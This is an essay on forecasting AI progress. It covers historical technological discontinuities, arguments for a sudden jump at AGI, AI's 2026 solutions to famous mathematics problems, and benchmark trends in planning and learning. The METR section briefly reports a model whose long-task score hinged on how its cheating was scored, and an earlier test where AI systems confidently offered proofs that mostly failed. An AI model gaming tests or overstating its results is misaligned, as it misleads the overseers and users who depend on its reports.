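How many years AI has lacked an ability may be a poor measure of failure, because effort has grown so fast. In mathematics, the number of new conjectures has grown about as quickly as the world's population, which Hisano and Sornette use as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians, so the attention each conjecture gets may have stayed fairly steady. AI researchers, by contrast, have worked on roughly the same handful of problems throughout, with far more money and computing power each decade. If effort doubles every two years, the last two years account for as much of it as all earlier years combined.

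Ord shows that a long record of failure is still a sign of difficulty if a problem's hazard rate rises as a power of time, but not if the rate rises exponentially. If hazard rates have risen as fast as the computing power behind the largest models, failures in the 1980s hardly matter for a forecast today. They matter much more if Bouchard is right that the money is going into larger models rather than into the science these problems need.

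### Measuring jumps in years of progress

Technologies that usually improve slowly sometimes jump far ahead of their past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures these jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

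AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure unmistakable. Of 38 trends in about 21 areas, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had a jump that was both large and robust. Such jumps occurred about once per thousand years of data in an average trend and accounted for 14 percent of its total progress.

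The 32 percent is too high for technology in general, because the AI Impacts (2019) researchers looked where jumps seemed likely. They started from about ninety suggestions, which they gathered by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count of 50 technologies, lists 12 with big jumps and assumes that a stricter check would confirm a third of them, which would leave 8 percent.

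Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
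| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

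The size of a jump depends heavily on how one extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships were growing linearly or exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along an even steeper curve, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that.

### What the jumps had in common

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace (2020) lists some possible reasons in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it already justified a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project spent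 about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so there was no series of slightly weaker nuclear bombs to build first. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the task, and that the physics alone doesn't explain the suddenness.

Several other jumps involved a threshold. Planes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The first that could was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and must travel at about 7,000 knots to get across, so the first one was bound to beat aircraft easily. Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

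Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose. The 16 trends in such features, which include ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and the Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its job had a large jump. Developers care a great deal about reliability and planning, which is a reason to expect smoother progress in both.

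Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

No event in the dataset caused large, robust jumps in several unrelated trends, which would be the closest parallel to a common cause. The pyramid counts three times only because AI Impacts measured the height of structures in three ways. The *Great Eastern* counts for two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight for two measures of speed across the Atlantic. Each of the other seven events affected a single trend. But AI Impacts wasn't looking for broad advances such as electricity, so their absence isn't strong evidence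 that they are rare.

AI Impacts studied only two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image recognition contest up to 2012. Neither had a jump of ten years, though the contest had only two years of earlier results.

Ten years is also a very demanding standard in a field as fast as AI. At the sevenfold speed that METR calculated for OpenAI's loss, the nine months since February 2026 equal a little over five years of progress at the old speed, so even if the whole gain had come in one step, it would have been less than five years ahead of the old trend. And if Hassabis is right that AGI is two to three years away at the present pace, all the remaining progress is too small to count as a jump. A solution could therefore come suddenly without being a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

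### Arguments for a jump at AGI

Some people expect a jump at AGI even if jumps are rare elsewhere. Their best-known argument comes from human evolution:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards.
2. Human brains have since grown to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with much the same basic design.
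3. Only humans do physics, build cities and fly to the Moon.
4. So a modest improvement to an AI system could also produce an enormous gain in ability (the weakest link).

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for skill at physics, and early humans weren't obviously far better at surviving and reproducing than other apes. AI developers do select for useful skills, so they would probably find a weaker version of those skills earlier, in the equivalent of a chimpanzee-sized brain.

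Human success may also owe more to groups than to individual brains, since language lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. The archaeological record fits this well. People with brains like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of that time.

These replies weaken the argument without refuting it. If language made the difference, one late addition to an already capable brain eventually had large effects, much like the tenth component that makes an AI office assistant useful. But that wouldn't mean all the abilities arrived at about the same time. Our ancestors came to walk upright, make stone tools and have large brains over several million years. Human evolution therefore looks more like gradual progress with sudden effects at the end than like a sudden solution.

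A related argument is that small differences in brain size among people seem to go with large differences in some skills, so extra hardware could bring outsized gains. AI Impacts answers that, if so, developers would already be using as much hardware as they could, leaving no large, easy improvement for late in development. AI development over the past 15 years fits this description fairly well.

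AI Impacts also considers the view, which Byrnes holds, that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. It replies that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused jumps. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't address Byrnes's specific evidence about the brain.

Steady technical progress could produce a jump in usefulness, as when slightly better boats allow people to reach the next island. AI Impacts doubts that this happens often with goals people care about. If a gun that fired at 500 meters a second were a hundred times as useful as a slightly slower one, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to make it. The gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so the jump in value for money would be small. Nuclear weapons fit this reasoning, since they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. But the reasoning holds only if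 people see the threshold coming. If Pachocki is right that abilities appear unpredictably as loss falls, AI developers may cross valuable thresholds by surprise.

Once one AGI exists, its developers could quickly run many copies. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software and that new programs usually replace slightly worse ones, which also exist in many copies. Copying can magnify a jump, but something else has to cause the jump.

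The argument from uneven skills is harder to dismiss. A system will match people at everything only when its weakest ability reaches human level, and by then it will be far better than people at many other things. AI Impacts replies that people can use a machine's strengths before it matches them at everything, as drivers do with satellite navigation. It concedes that this doesn't work for every strength. A safe driver with slow reactions, for example, gets no help from a computer that reacts quickly but can't steer safely.

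AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing, though it treats the question as open. It also relied on the rate of jumps in comparable past cases, which it called extremely low when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The finished dataset has 88, and Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought. The case against a jump at AGI is therefore somewhat weaker than the essay suggests, though its replies to the individual arguments mostly still hold.

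### Fame, records and human researchers

Fame distorts the conjecture data in two directions, and nobody has measured either effect. Hard conjectures are more likely to become famous, which makes lifetimes look too long. Bergal adds that people may forget old conjectures unless someone solves them, which would have the opposite effect.

The technology data depend on records, such as those people kept for centuries of building heights and ship speeds. There is no comparable series for learning on the job or coping with unfamiliar situations. Conjectures are also stated exactly and settled completely by a proof, whereas a system can become more reliable gradually. Bergal recommends the conjecture data only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble problems in mathematics.

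Nearly all the cases also come from a time when people did research without AI. At Bergal's rate, about one conjecture on a list of 84 should be solved every two years. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) counts 510 named open problems that AI-assisted papers reported as fully solved between March and August 2026, including several from before 1950. Many were less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that many of the problems AI has solved from the mathematician Paul Erdős's large collection were obscure. Even so, a hazard rate from the centuries before AI is probably too low for mathematics now.

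## AI and the open problems of mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and hundreds of less famous ones. The year is the best natural experiment so far on whether one cause can solve many old problems almost at once. Most of the problems had little in common except that people had failed to solve them for decades, and better AI solved all of them within months.

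### Results from May to December

| Date | Problem | Open since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture: how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart | 1946 | Disproved |
| July | Jacobian conjecture: whether a simple test guarantees that one polynomial map can undo another | 1939 | Disproved in three or more dimensions |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem: whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions | 1930s | Solved |
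| October 6 | 372 groups of results from across mathematics | Various | Full or partial solutions |
| October 26 | Yang–Mills existence: whether the theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined | 1950s | Proved |
| November 20 | Riemann hypothesis: how the prime numbers are spread out | 1859 | Proved |
| November 24 | Matrix multiplication: how fast the work grows as the tables of numbers get bigger | 1969 | Exponent is exactly 9/4 |
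| December 4 | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture: whether every space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly | 1950s | Disproved |

In a survey, AI researchers had predicted such results around 2054. Unreleased OpenAI models produced most of them, but Anthropic's models produced the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), which draws on a report in Nature, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge also had results similar to OpenAI's on the Poincaré conjecture and chose not to publish them. The results therefore did not come from a method known to only one company.

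People contributed to these results in varying degrees. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. He steered the search, and Claude far outpaced him toward the end. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. But Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on it themselves, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies using their work. A committee of outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November, but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that earlier human work behind it deserved more credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems. The Yang–Mills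 proof settles half of one, and the other half is still open.

Computers checked much of this work. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of an argument. No person could read it all. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day.

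### The October release

The October 6 release is more informative than the famous results because it includes the number of problems attempted. After its models had saturated its existing mathematics tests, OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. It then published 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families, each of which may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

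Nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. Mowshowitz quotes a line from the prompt that tells the model to resolve the problem even if it is "open". The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer broke down the results four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The last column below compares their figures with the number of problems OpenAI posed.

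| | Number | Share of the 372 | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families of results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Problem fully solved | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |

Hindustan Times (2026) counted only 127 problems with Lean code, or 34 percent. OpenAI had promised to keep adding Lean proofs, which may explain the difference. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues call repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The low share of counterexamples matters because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by searching through many candidates. Most of the October results prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

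The best-known result is a step toward proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is that certain zeros of Riemann's zeta function all lie on the center line of an infinitely tall strip. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that narrows along its length. The model's proof ruled them out in a quarter of the strip. The model also proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years.

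Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost about the same, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, much less than the alleged cost of Navier–Stokes alone.

### What a success rate of 9 percent means

Mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 problems a year at a rate of 0.6 percent, which fits Bergal's list of conjectures. The model fully solved about 234 within weeks, or nearly ten years' worth. Many of OpenAI's problems were probably easier than Bergal's famous conjectures, but even if mathematicians solved 5 percent a year, 234 would be more than a year's worth. A single cause therefore raised the hazard rates of many unrelated problems at once.

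It also left more than nine in ten of the problems open. Suppose a comparable advance in AI research had an independent 9.3 percent chance of providing each of the six missing abilities. It would have a 44 percent chance of providing at least one, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of providing all six. The six abilities are probably more closely related than 4,000 problems from all over mathematics, so the chance of getting all six would be higher than this, though nobody knows by how much.

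The rate also depends on which problems go into the set. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a success rate of 45 percent. At that rate the chance of all six would still be under 1 percent. Famous problems don't seem to have been harder for the model. It solved 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important, which is at least 18 percent of those it tried and about twice the overall rate. Famous problems may have more earlier work to build on, or OpenAI may have put extra effort into some of them, as it did for the zeta function. OpenAI hasn't published the list of failures, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of problems were hardest for the model.

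A 9 percent success rate could still be enough for a sudden solution if it recurred. Six such rounds a year would give each problem a 44 percent chance of being solved each year, close to the even chance that six independent problems need. Each round tends to leave the harder problems, which should lower the rate. However, the October release settled only part of the Riemann hypothesis and gave only an upper limit for the matrix multiplication exponent, and AI finished both within seven weeks. But those two problems attracted exceptional effort, so they are weak evidence about the other 3,600.

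Part of the apparent jump may also come from a backlog of problems that AI could already solve. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche de zeci de ani* describes a study from November in which GPT-5.5 Pro, a different OpenAI model, reproduced the unit distance result on its own in eight attempts. A developer quoted by Mowshowitz said that agents running on released models had already solved some of the October problems. Some of these problems could have been solved earlier if anyone had tried, and the solutions came close together because the attempts did. This effect is probably smaller for AI research, since companies have strong reasons to try each new model on the missing abilities immediately.

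Volker Strassen lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371, as *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) recounts. Many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually, but the November proof shows that no method can get below 2.25. Human-level planning and learning are possible, since people already do both, but the example is a good reason not to treat steady improvement, even over half a century, as proof that a goal is reachable.

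### Bouchard's missing example

In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025), Bouchard asked why language models had written trillions of tokens without "one example" of a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Bouchard took this as a sign that the models generalize very poorly, and doubted that even a million times more data and computing power would fix the problem.

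The question was understandable at the time. A month earlier, an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that OpenAI's researchers had to retract the claim.

But a possible counterexample had appeared five days before Bouchard's essay, when a team including the mathematician Terence Tao published results from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes many candidate programs, the system keeps the best ones, and the model builds on those. On most of the 67 problems the team tried, it only rediscovered the best known answer, but on a few it did better, and Tao was preparing two papers based on its findings (Dong-Ilbo's *AI,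 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025)). Whether this refutes Bouchard depends on how much of the credit belongs to the language model rather than to the search around it.

Clearer cases soon followed. On November 30 the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had proved a version of an Erdős problem in six hours. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) quotes Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, as saying that this was the easiest version and about as hard as a competition question. In December the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without help, using techniques from an unexpected area of algebraic geometry. In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) had correctly suggested that such discoveries might come first in pure mathematics,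 but its author doubted that an indisputable demonstration would come any time soon. The unit distance result provided one 11 months later, in May 2026.

Some of the ideas in AI's mathematical results are novel by the standards that people apply to one another. A new result needn't contain a new idea, and Leech and colleagues found little originality in the zeta function paper, whose main contribution is to make two existing methods work together. But Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample. Ciprian Manolescu, a topologist at Stanford, says the Poincaré proof contains new ideas, though it partly builds on his own work. Alpöge expects a step that Claude found in the Riemann proof to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", as Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s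 Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports.

Bouchard's statement was therefore doubtful when it appeared and plainly false six months later. The wider argument about generalization has lost its best evidence, at least in mathematics, because an AI system can't have memorized a proof that didn't yet exist. However, Bouchard also mentioned physics, biology, economics and philosophy, and progress in mathematics is much weaker evidence of what AI can do in those fields.

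The improvement was also gradual. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, told Sky News that during 2026 AI had risen from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Each stage took months, although the improvement would count as sudden if judged only by the dates of the solutions.

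### Why proofs are a favorable case

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a finished proof, and finding one requires no laboratory, customers or waiting. Developers can therefore let a model try millions of problems and automatically reward each success. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that this is why models have improved so much more at code and mathematics than at writing or consulting, where there is no clear measure to train on.

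Frequent failure also does little harm when answers can be checked. Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaEvolve could be wrong eight times in ten and still be useful, because the two correct ideas can lead to new research. Work that depends on reliability can't tolerate that many errors. Solving 9 percent of famous open problems is a major achievement, but a bookkeeping system would be useless if it got 9 percent of invoices right and couldn't identify which ones.

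OpenAI hasn't fully explained whether the October model could identify which problems it had solved. In an early 2026 test called First Proof, AI systems confidently offered proofs for all ten research problems, but only two held up, according to The Sociable. By October the published proofs contained far fewer known errors. That is real progress on reliability if the model itself identified its failures on the other 3,600 problems, but not if Lean or OpenAI's staff weeded out thousands of bad proofs. Mowshowitz points out that the model spent much of its effort checking its own work, which favors the first explanation.

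The results provide even less evidence about learning on the job. A typical October attempt lasted the equivalent of three hours and didn't require the model to remember anything from the previous week. The Riemann proof took six weeks, but Alpöge directed the work throughout. Developers also can't train on millions of attempts at learning on the job, because each test may take months.

### Two readings of the gap

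Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the mathematical results do carry over to AI research. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) summarizes a post in which he recalls that models mastered the hardest questions of a well-known American school competition in December 2024. He judged that those questions demanded more intellectual ability than most office work, and concluded that models were held back by gaps in knowledge, context and practical execution. Over the next two years developers worked on these gaps, and models became far better at coding, cybersecurity and acting as agents. Wang expects the same pattern in AI research. He argues that it is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be able to automate it, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

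The history he gives is evidence that skills can spread beyond mathematics, but coding and cybersecurity are also fields where a computer can often check whether an attempt worked. The argument also assumes that whatever is harder for people is harder for AI, which Hassabis's example of a system that wins olympiad medals but makes elementary mistakes contradicts. Wang's short list of what remains includes know-how, which workers learn on the job, and the inability to learn that way is one of the longest-standing gaps in AI.

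In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But most tests of progress toward that automation use tasks with easily checked answers, so the researchers have begun giving agents long, messy projects instead. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote.

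That is direct evidence of a gap in the kind of work that the feedback argument depends on. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth would require repeated tests over time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run such tests with newer models. The gap could also grow during rapid progress on both sides, if open-ended work improved more slowly.

The October release shows a similar gap within mathematics, where the same model could prove a theorem but fail to explain it. According to ACS, a mathematician who read the paper on one of his favorite problems found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". In the November paper on matrix multiplication, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that one of the intermediate steps was itself a major result about the minimum size of computer circuits, on a question that had been stuck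 since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced that result, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that it is unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed it. Recognizing what matters and explaining it are open-ended tasks that no proof checker can score.

The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a common cause mainly for abilities that developers can measure automatically. These probably include planning in a video game but not learning a job over half a year. So success in mathematics could be followed by years of delay elsewhere, unless developers had a dependable automatic judge of open-ended work. OpenAI was rumored in 2025 to have built one, a "universal verifier" that would make reinforcement learning work in every field, but The Decoder wrote in April 2026 that nothing concrete had appeared.

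## What tests show about each missing ability, and whether progress is gradual

Nothing can check planning or on-the-job learning the way a proof checker checks a proof, so researchers rely on proxy tests. Most of the best ones are less than two years old. Comparing scores from different dates gives some idea of whether these abilities are improving gradually or in jumps.

### Steady inputs and steady gains

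One reason to expect gradual progress is that AI companies add computing power and data to their models each year, and their researchers find many small improvements that later models keep. If abilities grow in step with these inputs, there will be no single moment when an ability arrives. For example, an AI that gets half of a firm's invoices right this year might get two thirds right next year.

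Measurements of loss support this picture. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found that the loss of a language model follows a power law:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in C lowers the loss by 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, however large the model already is. The pattern held while computing power grew more than a millionfold. If computing power grows fourfold every year, the loss falls by nearly 7 percent a year under this formula.

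Researchers call such formulas scaling laws, but they only describe how one method has behaved so far. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla did better than its predecessor, Gopher, with about the same computing power, a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much text. The sevenfold acceleration that METR calculated for OpenAI's loss this year is also hard to reconcile with one fixed curve.

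### When a smooth gain looks like a jump

A smooth fall in loss can produce sudden changes in test scores. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that they called emergent because small models lacked them and larger ones had them. In simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved steeply. Extrapolating from the smaller versions' scores would not have predicted this improvement.

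Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, its score is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
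| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would think the model had learned almost nothing until it reached 80 percent accuracy. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which accepts only an exact match.

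Their explanation probably covers many cases but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, even with smoother scoring, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain value. Strict scoring is also sometimes appropriate. A tax return with nine correct steps out of ten is still wrong, so progress that looks gradual to a researcher can be sudden for potential users.

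### Planning and long tasks

METR's time horizon is the best long-running measure of planning. It is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI system completes with a given probability. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure starts with skilled professionals, who do most of the tasks while METR records their times. METR then runs each AI system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

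P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's time horizon gives some evidence about planning because each task has to be one connected piece of work. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault.

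The first five figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
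| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it noted that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. According to Faisal, it now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet. At this pace, a horizon of one work week would grow to a work year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, so progress that looks steady on METR's logarithmic chart can still be very fast.

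The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones. Lee points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR little evidence for an upper limit. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

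A related measure has clearly jumped. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which Astra had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Its 50 percent horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was about three years ahead of that prediction, which is a lot in this field but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

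### Unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known measure of generalization. The first two versions use colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest built around these tests, every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

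ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Using fewer actions improves the score, so a player can't do well by trying everything.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 89 percent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 96 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

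Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the benchmark launched, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to R&D World. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in early July, and The Decoder reported 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 later that month. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was at 70 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 percent, according to Mowshowitz. All these scores are from the standard harness, the software around a model, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

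The same games are the best available measure of learning from few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions Astra needed with the number needed by about 500 members of the public. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency.

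Astra kept notes on the objects, rules and unfinished plans in each game, using a compact shorthand that resembled code. When ARC Prize also let it run programs, it built tools for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added combat rules and a way to predict the guards' patrols. A player with an accurate model of a game can test ideas in the model without using up actions.

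This is far less than AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice. But the comparison with people counts only experience within the game, and Astra had already learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Developers can also train their models on their own games in the same style, so hiding the test games prevents a model from memorizing the answers but not from practicing for the type of test. ARC Prize adds that its games are closed and predictable, unlike most of the world, and doesn't regard Astra as AGI.

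### Learning a board game

Epoch AI tried to avoid the problem of practice by basing its EBR-bench on an obscure game, Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. The part the models play takes an experienced person two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of attempts. A model can play ten times and take notes, and only its last two games count.

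Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gave the first results in July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't improve over 30 games, and completed far fewer objectives than the 20 an expert human completes. They kept making the same kind of mistake. Threats in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 suffered 2.1 fatigue a round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although the strongest might allow twice the score of the weakest.

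Later results were better. Epoch began to measure learning directly by subtracting a model's score in a two-game run from its score after a longer run. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that these differences were negative or indistinguishable from zero in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three.

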